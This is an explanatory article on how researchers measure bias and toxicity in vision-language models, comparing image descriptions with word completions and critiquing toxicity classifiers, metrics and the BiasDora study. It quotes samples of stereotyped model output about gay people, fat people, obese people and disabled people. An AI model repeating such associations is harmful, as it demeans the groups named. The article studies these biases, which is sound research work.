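# Bias and toxicity in vision-language models: image descriptions compared with text completions

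## How a model describes a picture and how it completes a text

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes images and text as input and writes text. It joins an image encoder, which turns a picture into lists of numbers called vectors, to a language model, which produces text one piece at a time. People use these models to caption photographs, answer questions about documents and hold conversations that include pictures. The same model can therefore write about a person from a photograph and an instruction (image-to-text) or from words alone, which it continues or answers (text-to-text).

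Image descriptions and text completions can both insult people or repeat stereotypes about their groups. Researchers compare the two to learn whether a model writes about people more negatively, offensively or stereotypically when a picture shows them than when text names them, and what causes any difference.

### From the input to the words

A researcher looking for bias against blind people might ask a language model to complete the sentence "This blind person is a...". Software splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a vector for each one in a table learned during training. The model passes the vectors through its layers and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The vocabulary of the Gemma 4 models, described in Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), has 262,000 entries. The software picks one token, often by a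 random draw weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the sentence and runs the model again. One draw might give "musician" and the next "beggar", so researchers repeat the same prompt many times. The word "blind" is in the input from the start, so every prediction depends on it.

Now give the model a photograph of a man with a white cane, and the instruction "Describe this person". The encoder cuts the photograph into small squares called patches, 16 pixels to a side in most Gemma 4 models, and computes vectors that record what the patches show. The language model cannot use these vectors directly, because the encoder has its own way of representing things. A connector converts them. In LLaVA, an influential early model that Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, built, the connector is a single matrix:

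H = W · Z

Z stands for the encoder's vectors, W for the matrix, and H for the converted vectors, which have the same size as the vectors for words. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, write the whole chain in one line, given here in slightly simplified notation:

p(a | x, q) = f(a | [P(E(x)); emb(q)])

The encoder E turns the picture x into vectors, and the connector P converts them. The semicolon means that the converted vectors come before the word vectors emb(q) of the instruction q. The language model f then assigns a probability to each possible answer a, working one token at a time, exactly as it did with the sentence.

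The two inputs still differ a good deal. The sentence fragment fills about half a dozen positions in the language model's input, while a picture in Gemma 4 can fill up to 1,120, depending on the setting. Those positions carry the man's clothes, his posture, the street, the light and the cane, but not the word "blind". Lee and colleagues traced how a picture of a dog on grass passes through a very large language model, and found that the patches showing the dog already pointed to the word "dog" at layer 12 of 78. A white cane would presumably be represented in much the same way, as something close to the word "cane". The model would still have to infer that the man is blind, and it may not do so.

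The language model also contributes expectations that it learned from text. Lee and colleagues measured this with MMMU, a set of exam questions that come with images. Their model answered 63.6% correctly without the images and 71.4% with them, compared with 26.4% for guessing. Exam questions are very different from descriptions of people, but the result shows how much of an apparently visual answer can come from the words. In *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals*, Howard, Fraser and colleagues (2024) say that bias in these models is difficult to study because the picture and the text both contribute to the output, and the output alone does not show what each contributed.

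Some models do not follow the design of encoder, connector and language model. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 has no separate encoder. A single matrix multiplication converts larger patches, 48 pixels to a side, into input for the language model, which does the remaining processing. It makes little sense to ask whether a bias in such a model comes from the encoder or from the language model.

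### What each stage of training changes

Developers usually start by pretraining the language model and the encoder separately. The language model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text, and the encoder learns from pictures, often by matching them with their captions. Developers then train the connector while keeping both halves frozen, which means their parameters don't change. Many then train all the parts together. For Alibaba's Qwen3-VL models, the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) gives about 67 billion tokens of training for the connector alone, then about 2.1 trillion for all the parts together. Google DeepMind, by contrast, kept the Gemma 4 encoders frozen. In native multimodal pretraining, developers instead train one model from scratch on text interleaved with images. In the version that *More Than Seeing* (2026) describes, the model learns only from its errors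 on the text tokens. According to *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026), the developers of Kimi K3, a recent Chinese model, trained its encoder from scratch by next-token prediction. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) notes that many models still add vision to a language model trained only on text.

Visual instruction tuning turns a model that continues text into one that carries out requests about pictures. Liu and colleagues, who introduced the method, had few examples of such requests to train on. They gave captions and the coordinates of objects to a text-only version of GPT-4 and had it write 158,000 conversations, descriptions and reasoning exercises as if it could see the pictures. GPT-4 could only guess at details the captions left out. Liu and colleagues first trained the connector alone on 595,000 pairs of images and captions, then trained the connector and the language model together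 on the new data. They kept the encoder frozen throughout. Researchers still use this recipe for controlled experiments, as in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), but developers now typically update all the parts in the second stage, according to the *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026). Both approaches change the language model, so training on pictures can alter what the model writes without one. The Qwen team made a third of its 1.2 million instruction examples text-only.

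Instruction tuning also changes how a model responds to the test sentence. A model that has only been pretrained continues the fragment "This blind person is a...". An instruction-tuned model normally receives the fragment in a chat message and may respond with a request for the rest of the sentence. Test designers therefore tend to put the fragment inside an instruction, so the test also depends on how that instruction is worded.

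Safety training makes the responses that the developers want more likely, and the others less so. Google DeepMind's policies for Gemma 4 rule out hate speech, such as text that dehumanizes members of protected groups, and harassment. One common method uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of them marked as better. *ContraSafe-VL* (2026) gives the formula for prompts that contain a picture:

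L = −log σ(β[r(y⁺; m, q) − r(y⁻; m, q)])

Here m is the picture, q the question, y⁺ the better response and y⁻ the worse one. The term r measures how much more likely a response has become than before this stage, β sets the strength of the training, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss L falls as the better response becomes more likely relative to the worse one. *ContraSafe-VL* adds a second term that keeps the words fixed and swaps the picture, because a question that is harmless with one photograph can be harmful with another. The loss depends only on the text the model writes, so it acts mainly on the language model and changes the connector and encoder only if the developers leave them unfrozen. A model that responds safely to written requests may not do so when they include pictures, and developers test the two cases separately. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra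 System Card* (2026) reports tests for forbidden requests that combine text with images.

### Bias, stereotype, toxicity and sentiment

Howard and colleagues define bias as a tendency to produce different output for inputs that refer to different social attributes, such as race or gender, where the difference leads to representational harm and perpetuates stereotypes. Representational harm comes from how a text portrays a group, unlike the harm of, say, being refused a loan. A model that insulted everyone equally would be offensive but not biased by this definition, so studies distinguish how high a score is from how much it differs between groups.

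A dimension is a characteristic by which researchers group people when looking for differences. *BiasDora* (Raj, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) uses nine dimensions, which are age, disability, gender, nationality, physical appearance, race or colour, religion, sexual orientation and socio-economic status. A descriptor is the word or phrase that names a group within a dimension, such as "blind person".

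*Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision–Language Models* (Fraser and Kiritchenko, 2024) defines stereotyping as making assumptions about an individual because of the group they appear to belong to. One of its tests shows a model pictures of people in hospital scrubs and asks whether each person is a doctor or a nurse. The pictures do not show which answer is correct, and the paper considers the model unbiased if it either declines to choose or chooses each job in the same proportions regardless of the person's gender and skin colour.

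Sentiment is how positive or negative a text is overall. Toxicity is a classifier's estimate that a text is rude, insulting or hateful. Negative sentiment and toxicity often occur together, but "The blind man looks lost and unhappy" is negative without being toxic, since it insults nobody. Raj and colleagues found a similar link between "blind person" and "despair" in image descriptions. A text can also be stereotyped without being negative. "Asians are studious" sounds like a compliment but assigns a trait to people because of their group. When Raj and colleagues had image generators draw people, they found a link between "Asians" and "educated", and they point out that sentiment and toxicity scores tend to miss such cases. A low toxicity score is therefore weak evidence that a description is free of stereotypes.

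### Why the two outputs are hard to compare

Suppose that a model completes "This blind person is a..." with "burden", but responds to a photograph of a blind man with a friendly paragraph about a man out for a walk. Differences between the two tests could explain this result even if pictures don't make the model kinder. The sentence names the disability, while the photograph only hints at it. The sentence also asks for a noun that sums up a person, while the instruction given with the photograph asks for a description. Finally, the length of the output affects how bias is measured. One unkind word in a paragraph is easy to miss among fifty neutral ones, but if the researcher counts any unkind word at all, a paragraph has more chances than a single word to contain one.

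Published studies have the same problem. In the text task, Raj and colleagues asked for a word beginning with a given letter. In the image task, they asked for impressions, stereotypes or associations, and allowed up to 200 tokens. GPT-4o did both tasks, but among the openly available models, Llama 3 did the text task and LLaVA did the image task. The toxicity classifier was given whole sentences from the text task but isolated words from the image task. The study was designed to uncover associations that nobody had listed in advance, and it suits that aim better than it suits comparing the two kinds of output.

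The wording of the prompt alone can change the result. Howard and colleagues gave the same pictures to the same five open models and found larger average gaps in toxicity between groups defined by race and gender when they asked for five keywords about a person's characteristics than when they asked for a description.

A change of model is harder to spot, because the two models may share a name. In *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), researchers had two models write stories for a user whose gender they revealed. The text-only Qwen2.5-7B, told the gender in words, scored 21.43 for gender bias. The related vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, shown an image instead, scored 27.32. The researchers suggest that a picture, which gives the cue less openly than a sentence like "I'm a woman", may set off biases that an open statement does not, or that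 the extra training on images may have made the second model more biased in general. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, though testing Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the written cue as well would have helped.

A fair comparison has to use the same model, parameters and sampling settings for both inputs. The instruction, the length and format of the answer, and the scoring method also have to stay the same, and both inputs should give the same social information. For the blind man, that means replacing the sentence fragment with a written scene ("A blind man with a white cane is waiting at a bus stop"), followed by "Describe this person", and then giving the same instruction with a photograph of that scene. The match will never be perfect, because any photograph shows more than its caption mentions. Researchers can at least check that the model recognises the group in the picture, since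 a model that misses the cane cannot show a bias about blindness.

Rezaei, Asgary and Jalili Sabet (2026), in *Melange*, come close to this standard with multiple-choice questions. They gave 23 models the same ambiguous situations, once in words and once in generated images, and counted how often each model chose "unknown", the only answer that the situation supported. The share of "unknown" answers fell in every model when the image replaced the text, by an average of 0.291 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models identified the groups in the images 90 to 95% of the time, so failure to recognize them does not explain the drop. The answer options also differed between versions, naming the two people in the text version and giving their positions, left or right, in the image version.

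That result is the opposite of the one in *BiasDora*, where toxic associations appeared mostly in word completions and image descriptions scored low. The two findings can both be true because Raj and colleagues looked for offensive words, while Rezaei and colleagues looked for unwarranted choices between two people. A model may well describe the man with the cane politely and still pick him when asked which of two people in a picture is incompetent.

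## How negativity, toxicity and disparity are scored

Researchers who compare the two kinds of output soon have more text than anyone can read, so most use software to give each text a numerical score. Howard and colleagues, for example, used it on over 57 million responses from five open models. The scores depend on which tool researchers choose, how much text they give it at once and how they combine the results. With some tools, merely mentioning a group can also change the score.

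### Sentiment and regard

A sentiment classifier labels a text as positive, neutral or negative, or gives it a number on that scale. VADER, a widely used rule-based classifier, looks up each word in a list of words that people have rated, adjusts for things such as negation, and combines the ratings. Other classifiers are neural networks trained on labelled examples. Both kinds measure the tone of the whole text, regardless of whom it is about.

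Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter*, proposed regard as a better measure of bias than sentiment. Regard records whether a text would make readers think more or less highly of the group it mentions. "XYZ, known for his kindness, had died alone", where XYZ stands for a member of any group, has negative sentiment but positive regard. "XYZ was a pimp and her friend was happy" has positive sentiment but negative regard. Two popular sentiment tools gave a neutral rating to a sentence about someone who had worked as a pimp for 15 years.

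To compare sentiment with regard, Sheng and colleagues had three raters label 360 sentences that language models had written about people for both measures. They replaced every mention of the group with XYZ so that the raters' prejudices would not affect the labels. In sentences about how much respect someone enjoyed, the human labels for sentiment and regard correlated at 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. In sentences about occupations, the correlation was only 0.70, because a job title can carry a judgement without any emotional word. VADER's scores correlated with the human regard labels at 0.61 overall. Many test pictures show people at work, so sentiment alone is a doubtful guide to regard in descriptions of them.

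Sheng and colleagues then trained a classifier to predict regard, using 212 sentences. It correctly labelled just under 80% of the test sentences, but there were only 30, so each one accounts for more than three percentage points. All the sentences were about men, women, Black, White, gay or straight people. Raj and colleagues later used regard scores for nine dimensions, including disability and physical appearance, for which the original experiment gives no evidence of accuracy.

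### Toxicity classifiers

To score toxicity, Raj and colleagues used a version of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019 that represents text as vectors but does not continue it. The calculation has three steps:

s(x) = σ(h(f(x)))

RoBERTa, written f, turns the whole text x into one vector. A small final layer h turns that vector into a single number, which σ maps to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts f and h until comments that people labeled toxic get high scores and other comments get low scores.

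The comments came from three public competitions that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, ran between 2018 and 2020. They were originally posted on Wikipedia and through Civil Comments, a commenting system for news sites. *Characterizing Large Language Model Geometry Helps Solve Toxicity Detection and Generation* (2023) puts the English parts of the competitions at about two million examples. Up to ten people rated each comment as very toxic, toxic, not toxic or hard to say, according to Unitary's documentation for *unbiased-toxic-roberta*, another classifier trained on Jigsaw data. A comment counted as toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and somewhat likely to make the reader leave a discussion. The classifier may work less well on descriptions of photographs, which are not contributions to a discussion. Unitary also warns that swear words and insults usually raise the score whatever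 the author meant by them.

Howard and colleagues used Perspective, a free online service from Jigsaw that returns a toxicity score between 0 and 1, along with scores for attributes such as insult and identity attack. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, found 241 papers that use or study it, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models. They argue that its scores have no stable interpretation. A score of 0.7 does not mean that 70% of readers would object, or that the text is worse than one scoring 0.6 by any fixed amount. Jigsaw set the scale using data that was half toxic, a far higher proportion than in ordinary text. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* compared the scores with people's opinions. Where Perspective gave a 90% likelihood of toxicity, only half the participants agreed. Participants who identified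 as LGBTQ+ had 1.64 times the odds of calling a comment toxic that others did, with all other factors held constant.

Many studies turn the score into a yes or no by choosing a threshold, and 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 have all been used. The scores themselves have also shifted, because Jigsaw has retrained Perspective without always announcing it. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues (2023) rescored a well-known collection of sentence openings in February 2023 and found that 11,676 counted as toxic, down from 21,744 in 2020. They also rescored the outputs of 37 language models in a public ranking, and one OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd although its outputs had not changed. A study of text completions from 2020 and a study of image descriptions from 2024 may therefore report different toxicity only because the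 classifier changed in between.

Researchers will soon be unable to check Perspective's scores, because Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the last day of the service, with no direct help for users moving to an alternative. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million existing texts, which will help with old datasets but not with new descriptions. They recommend classifiers that anyone can download and keep in a fixed version, though they found none that also comes with a clear account of what it measures and where it stops being valid.

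### Level and disparity

An average toxicity score gives the level, or how toxic a model's texts are overall. To find a disparity, researchers have to compare groups. Howard and colleagues did this with 171,000 computer-generated pictures in sets. All the pictures in a set show nearly the same scene, such as a cook in a kitchen, and differ only in the apparent race, gender or physical characteristics of the person. The model responds to each picture in the set, Perspective scores the responses, and the disparity for the set is

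MaxToxicity = highest toxicity score in the set − lowest toxicity score in the set

The invented scores below show how it behaves for three models and a set of four pictures.

| Model | Thin man | Thin woman | Obese man | Obese woman | Average | MaxToxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.02 |

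Model C produces insults about every group but gets the same MaxToxicity as model A, which produces none. Model B is much less toxic than C on average, but its toxicity varies widely between groups. A study that reports only one of the two columns on the right will miss either C's insults or B's discrimination.

Howard and colleagues calculated MaxToxicity for every set and reported the average and the 90th percentile, the value that a tenth of the sets exceed. One version of LLaVA, asked for five keywords about people who differed in physique and gender, had an average of 0.21 and a 90th percentile of 0.42. The difference was modest in most sets, but in a substantial minority at least one picture led to words that were much more toxic than those for another.

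The measure has weaknesses, some of which Howard and colleagues point out. It does not show which group got the worst text, or whether the same group got it every time. If the obese man gets the worst text in one set and the thin woman in the next, the result looks the same as consistent discrimination against one of them. Researchers have to check each group's scores to find out who is affected.

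A model that samples its words at random will produce slightly different scores even for identical pictures, and the gap between the highest and lowest scores grows with the number of pictures. If scores varied evenly between 0 and 0.2 by chance alone, the expected gap would be about 0.16 in a set of 10 pictures and 0.19 in a set of 30. The physique and gender sets had 10 pictures and the physique and race sets had 30, so part of any difference between the two results comes from the size of the sets. Scoring several responses to the same picture would show how much of a gap is noise.

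The measured disparity also depends on which attribute is scored. When Howard and colleagues asked the same LLaVA model to describe pictures of people who differed in race and gender, the average gap was 0.05 for toxicity but 0.32 for flirtation, another Perspective attribute. The two scales may not be comparable, but a reader who saw only the toxicity figure would conclude that the model treated everyone much the same.

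### Toxicity probability and WInToRe

A different family of scores comes from research on how often language models become offensive. Wang, Yi and colleagues (2023), in *ToViLaG*, applied two of them to models that caption pictures. They gave each model N pictures and collected K captions for each. Toxicity probability, or TP, is the share of pictures for which at least one caption has a toxicity score above a threshold τ, usually 0.5:

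TP = (number of pictures with at least one caption above τ) / N

TP counts a picture with one toxic caption out of ten the same as a picture with ten out of ten. It also depends heavily on K, the number of captions per picture. If a model writes a toxic caption one time in a hundred, whatever the picture, TP is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%, with 10 captions per picture, 22% with 25, and 63% with 100. Work on text completions has often used 25 samples per prompt, while Wang and colleagues used 10 per picture, so the published figures for text and pictures can't be compared directly.

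Wang and colleagues designed their own score, WInToRe, to avoid these problems and to take account of how toxic the input was. For a series of M thresholds it compares the share of toxic inputs with the share of toxic outputs, then averages the differences:

WInToRe = (1/M) Σₘ [share of inputs above τₘ − share of outputs above τₘ]

The score runs from −1 to 1, and a higher score means a less toxic model. With many thresholds spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average share of texts above a threshold equals their average toxicity, so WInToRe is approximately the average toxicity of the inputs minus the average toxicity of the outputs.

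Suppose a model receives violent photographs with an average toxicity of 0.90 and writes captions that average 0.10. Its WInToRe is 0.80. The same model then receives holiday photographs that average 0.02 and writes captions that average 0.05. These captions are less toxic than the first set, but the model's WInToRe falls to −0.03 because the input contained almost no toxicity. The score is therefore useful for ranking models on the same pictures but misleading for comparing results across different sets of inputs. Even on the same pictures, it can rank models differently from TP. Of the nine captioning models that Wang and colleagues ranked, CLIP-ViL did best on TP and OFA did best on WInToRe.

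Toxicity scores for pictures and text are also hard to compare. Wang and colleagues used classifiers for pornography, violence and blood on pictures and Perspective on text, so a value of 0.3 on one scale has no fixed relation to 0.3 on the other. A photograph of a man with a white cane would score close to zero, while the words "This blind person is a..." might not, if Perspective reacts to the word "blind". The text version would then be scored more leniently because of toxicity its input never contained. Neither TP nor WInToRe compares social groups, so researchers looking for a disparity have to calculate both metrics for each group separately.

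### Language models as judges

Because sentiment and toxicity scores tend to miss polite stereotypes, some researchers use a language model as a judge. The model receives the text, an instruction and usually a scale, and writes a rating. Raj and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate how biased each pairing of a descriptor and a word was, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely"). Howard and colleagues started with words that models used unusually often for one group and had GPT-4o pick out those that could reinforce a stereotype.

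Both teams compared the judge with people. On a sample of 500 pairs, Raj and colleagues found an average agreement of 73.68%. That is hard to interpret without knowing how often the two would agree by accident. A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

A is the observed agreement and C is the agreement expected by chance. If all five ratings were equally common, C would be 0.2, and an observed agreement of 73.68% would give a respectable kappa of 0.67. If most pairs got the same rating and C were 0.5, the same percentage would give a kappa of 0.47.

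Howard and colleagues reported a precision of 0.82, meaning that people agreed with 82% of the words GPT-4o picked out. Roughly one in five words on the final lists was therefore a false positive. Precision does not measure how many stereotypes GPT-4o missed, so complete lists could be much longer.

GPT-4o was also one of the models tested in both studies. Both papers acknowledge that the judge's biases could affect the results. For example, a model that links a nationality with crime may not flag that link in the material it judges. Using a judge from another developer would reduce the risk, though models trained on similar text may share biases. Hartmann and colleagues ask researchers to publish the judge's settings and instructions, since a change in either can change the ratings. Multiple-choice tests avoid the problem of a biased judge because researchers only have to count how often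 a model answers "unknown".

### Errors on words that name groups

Hartmann and colleagues recount that in Jigsaw's own early tests, Perspective scored harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" as toxic. Identity words appear in many abusive comments, so a classifier trained on such comments can learn to treat the words themselves as a sign of abuse. Hartmann and colleagues also cite studies in which classifiers flagged African-American English, LGBTQ+ content and reclaimed slurs too often.

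Nejadgholi, Kiritchenko and colleagues examined a related error, which can occur when a sentence pairs a group with a negative word, in *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships* (2023). They used 140 hateful sentences such as "[group] are disgusting" and 140 that object to such hatred, such as "You have to stop calling [group] disgusting". The groups included women, gay people, Black people and disabled people. Three RoBERTa classifiers, one of them trained on Jigsaw comments, labelled most of the sentences in both sets abusive at a wide range of thresholds.

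Nejadgholi and colleagues scored each classifier by averaging its accuracy across all thresholds and subtracting the average from 1. A classifier that gives everything the same score is right half the time on this test and gets 0.50. The Jigsaw classifier got 0.40, and the other two got 0.41 and 0.50. Even the best was therefore right only 60% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing.

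This mistake is also a risk in image tests. Among other instructions, Raj and colleagues told their models to identify stereotypes linked to a picture. A model might respond that people wrongly assume blind men are helpless. Because the response contains both the group and the negative word, a classifier like these could well score it as if the model had called blind men helpless.

Howard and colleagues checked Perspective on their own material. Three of them labelled 50 model responses as offensive or not, with a kappa of 0.88. Adding Perspective as a fourth rater, with a threshold of 0.3, left kappa unchanged. On 50 responses that explicitly called the person Black, kappa was 0.86 among the human raters but 0.72 with Perspective included. This drop understates the problem, because half of the pairs in a group of four raters consist of two humans. Agreement between Perspective and the humans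 alone must have been about 0.58. In the disagreements, Perspective had flagged texts that mentioned a person's race together with a weapon. One described a Black policewoman by a busy road with a gun in her holster, which none of the human raters found offensive.

A picture of a White policewoman might lead to the same sentence without any mention of race, since descriptions often leave out traits that the writer considers the default. The sentence that mentions race would get the higher toxicity score, and MaxToxicity would show a disparity even though both sentences were equally polite. Why the model mentions race in only one case is a fair question, but it is a separate problem from toxicity.

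Body size raises the same question. Howard and colleagues list "overweight", "heavyset", "lazy" and "incompetent" among the words that models used unusually often for pictures of obese Latino people. A classifier may give all four a high score, although the first two describe something visible in the picture and the others are prejudices. The first check with human raters used responses about personality. Some of the largest gaps came from a different instruction, which asked for a person's characteristics and so invited words about the body. Human ratings of the responses to that instruction would show how much of the gap for obese people comes from insults rather than description.

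Classifiers also miss harmful content. In *Harm is not Universal*, Xu, Thieme and colleagues (2026) had experts on disability examine 2,400 computer-generated pictures that standard image safety classifiers had passed. Half were for a project on blindness and low vision and half for one on dwarfism. The experts found harmful portrayals in 32.2% of the first half and 37.5% of the second, such as blind people wearing blindfolds in daily life or adults with dwarfism who look like children. GPT-4o judged the pictures better when given written guidelines and examples, reaching 0.50 for one community and 0.78 for the other on F1, a score that combines precision with the share of harmful pictures found. The best classifiers reach about 0.9 on general harms. A toxicity classifier would probably also pass a text that calmly describes a blind man pouring tea in a blindfold, because it contains no rude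 words.

### Words, sentences and paragraphs

The amount of text a classifier receives at once changes the result even if the classifier makes no mistakes. If nine sentences of a ten-sentence description score 0.02 for toxicity and the other scores 0.90, the average is 0.11, which looks harmless. The maximum, 0.90, looks alarming, and the share of toxic sentences is 10%. For a single completed sentence, the average and maximum are the same, and the share of toxic sentences can only be 0 or 100%.

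Suppose every sentence a model writes has an independent 2% chance of being toxic. A one-sentence completion is then toxic 2% of the time, and a ten-sentence description contains a toxic sentence about 18% of the time. Counting toxic outputs would make the model seem nine times as toxic when it describes images, even though the rate per sentence is the same.

Even when a whole paragraph is submitted at once, a tool may score only part of it. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, or about 80 English words, a limit its public documentation does not mention. Howard and colleagues allowed up to 512 tokens per response. Most responses were much shorter, but the scoring could have missed an insult near the end of a long backstory. The regard classifier that Sheng and colleagues trained processed at most 50 tokens, enough for a sentence but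 not for a paragraph.

Scoring single words causes different problems. Raj and colleagues used a statistical filter to keep the words from image descriptions that were most specific to each descriptor, then scored those words one at a time. This removes the context, as they intended, but also any negation. If a model writes that the man in the picture is not dangerous, the classifier scores "dangerous" on its own. Words can also be ambiguous without context, and Raj and colleagues note that "black" in a description of a lawyer may refer to the clothes.

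The researchers scored word completions as whole sentences, so the classifier also received the descriptor they had written. Some of their roughly 400 descriptors are already rude, including "ugly person" and a slur for people with intellectual disabilities. A sentence with such a descriptor may score as toxic whatever word the model adds. One remedy is to score the same sentence with a harmless ending and subtract that score from the original. If "This ugly person is a teacher" scored 0.50 and "This ugly person is a nuisance" scored 0.65, only 0.15 would be due to the model's word, "nuisance".

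Leaving the descriptor out of the scored text would be simpler but would hide some of the worst results. Raj and colleagues found that GPT-4o completed a sentence about a fat person with "whale". On its own, "whale" names an animal, and a toxicity classifier should not flag it. The word is an insult only in combination with the descriptor, so the insult is lost when the same word comes from an image description and is scored alone.

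## Word completions and image descriptions compared directly

*BiasDora* is the most direct comparison of word completions with image descriptions. In it, Raj and colleagues found toxic language mostly in the word completions. Developers have since replaced the models in the study, so its 2024 percentages are a poor guide to current systems. The method is still worth examining because parts of it could have exaggerated the difference between the two kinds of output.

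Most bias tests check whether a model repeats known stereotypes, such as the link between women and nursing. Raj and colleagues instead had models produce many words about each group and searched those words for unexpected associations.

### The two tasks

The roughly 400 descriptors came from CrowS-Pairs, an existing collection of sentences for testing stereotypes.

In the text task, GPT-4o and the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 completed sentences given the first letter of the missing word, such as "This pierced person is a t_". Raj and colleagues supplied the letter to vary the completions. They say that without it, models tend to choose the most likely biased words, which hides less obvious associations. Of the five templates, one described a single person, one described the group in the plural, and the other three called for an adjective, a noun or a verb. The researchers ran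 each sentence ten times for every letter of the alphabet, giving 260 completions per descriptor and template.

Two image generators, OpenAI's DALL-E 3 and the openly available Stable Diffusion, produced pictures of the same groups for the image task, drawing each descriptor ten times from prompts such as "Generate an image of a pierced person". GPT-4o and LLaVA then wrote about the pictures in response to four kinds of instruction.

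| Instruction | What the model had to provide |
|---|---|
| Subjective | Opinions, feelings or emotions about the picture |
| Stereotypical | Stereotypes or preconceived ideas linked to the picture |
| Implicit | The first words or phrases it associates with the picture |
| Lexical | Adjectives, nouns and verbs for the person's traits, identity and actions |

The models also wrote neutral descriptions, limited to what the pictures visibly showed, which the researchers used to study the image generators.

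The paper groups GPT-4o's image results with DALL-E 3's and LLaVA's with Stable Diffusion's, so the two models seem to have described different pictures. *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (Hirota, 2025) argues that tests of gender bias in vision-language models often measure reactions to unrelated features of the input, so any difference between GPT-4o and LLaVA may come partly from the image generators.

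### From words to associations

A word that a model uses for everybody reveals nothing about one group in particular. Raj and colleagues dealt with this by scoring each pair of a descriptor d and a word w with tf-idf, a formula that search engines have long used to find the words most typical of a document:

score(d, w) = tf(d, w) × idf(w)

The term frequency, tf, is the number of times the word appears with the descriptor. The inverse document frequency, idf, shrinks as the word appears with more descriptors. In its usual form it is

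idf(w) = ln(N / df(w))

where N is the number of descriptors and df(w) is the number of descriptors that the word appears with.

Suppose a model uses "lonely" 8 times for "blind person". If "lonely" appears with only 10 of the 400 descriptors, its idf is ln 40, or 3.69, and the pair scores 29.5. If it appears with 200 descriptors, its idf is ln 2, or 0.69, and the same 8 uses score 5.5. A word that appears with all 400 descriptors scores zero however often the model uses it. A word that the model uses only once across all descriptors scores 6.0, which is more than "lonely" scores in the second case. The formula can therefore rank a word used once above a word used repeatedly for the same descriptor, if the repeated word also appears with many other descriptors.

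Raj and colleagues then filtered the pairs. As they describe it, they kept those whose scores lay within one standard deviation of the average. This rule is strange for the purpose because it discards unusually high scores as well as unusually low ones, and the high scores belong to the words most specific to a group. If the scores followed a normal distribution, about 68% of the pairs would remain. According to the printed counts, the filter kept 49% of GPT-4o's pairs from the singular template and 32% of Llama's, but only about 9% of the pairs from image descriptions. At least some of the totals appear to include repeats, which may explain part of the gap, but the filter still affected the two tasks unequally.

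The surviving pairs then went through a significance test. A p-value is the probability of seeing a link at least this strong if the word and the descriptor had nothing to do with each other, and the researchers kept pairs with a p-value below 5%. With so many pairs, that threshold lets a lot through by accident. Adding up the counts that the paper gives for each template and instruction (leaving out the neutral descriptions) produces these totals:

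| Task and model | Pairs left after the filter | Pairs that passed the test | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word completions, GPT-4o | 101,709 | 5,230 | 5.1% |
| Word completions, Llama 3 | 169,794 | 11,113 | 6.5% |
| Image descriptions, GPT-4o | 439,033 | 19,379 | 4.4% |
| Image descriptions, LLaVA | 434,510 | 17,947 | 4.1% |

An ordinary test at this threshold would pass about 5% of the pairs even if no word had a real link to any group, and the shares in the table are close to that. The associations could still be real, because the paper does not specify how the p-values were calculated, and a method that ranks each score against the others would pass roughly 5% of the pairs whether or not the links were real. But appearing on the list is not enough to show that a particular link, such as the one between "alcoholic person" and "widowed" in image descriptions, is real.

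The standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 100,000 pairs, the threshold would fall from 0.05 to 0.0000005. Raj and colleagues mention the correction in the published paper and include the corrected p-values with their data. But the counts in the paper probably do not reflect the correction, because they are the same as in the version they posted in July 2024, which does not mention it.

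Image descriptions went through one further step. If an image generator draws every blind person on an empty grey street, any model will mention the street, and the association comes from the generator. The researchers therefore subtracted the associations found in the neutral descriptions from those found under the other four instructions. With invented words for "blind person", the subtraction looks like this:

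{cane, street, despair} − {cane, street} = {despair}

The cane and the street were in the picture, but the describing model added "despair". The subtraction can also remove too much. If a model includes "sad" in a supposedly neutral description, it has added its own judgement, but the method attributes the word to the generator. Word completions had no equivalent step, so this kind of error could only make the image descriptions look better. The size of the effect is unclear, because the July version does not mention the subtraction either, and its counts are identical.

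### What the study found

Even in the two least affected dimensions, more than 20% of word completions were negative. GPT-4o linked "gays" with "immoral" and "lesbian" with "maniac", and Llama linked "obese people" with "narcissistic".

Image descriptions varied more with the instruction. For gender and sexual orientation, negative associations were close to zero under some instructions, though GPT-4o's reached almost 20% for sexual orientation when asked for its first associations. Negative associations remained prominent for disability in GPT-4o's descriptions and for physical appearance in LLaVA's. The examples are milder than those from the text task. They pair "pierced person" with "rebellious", "fat person" with "unhealthy", and "student" with "broke".

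Word completions and image descriptions differed most clearly in toxicity. Both language models produced toxic completions, especially about disability and sexual orientation. Image descriptions from GPT-4o and LLaVA had low toxicity, except for LLaVA's descriptions in the gender dimension, where 16% of the associations counted as toxic.

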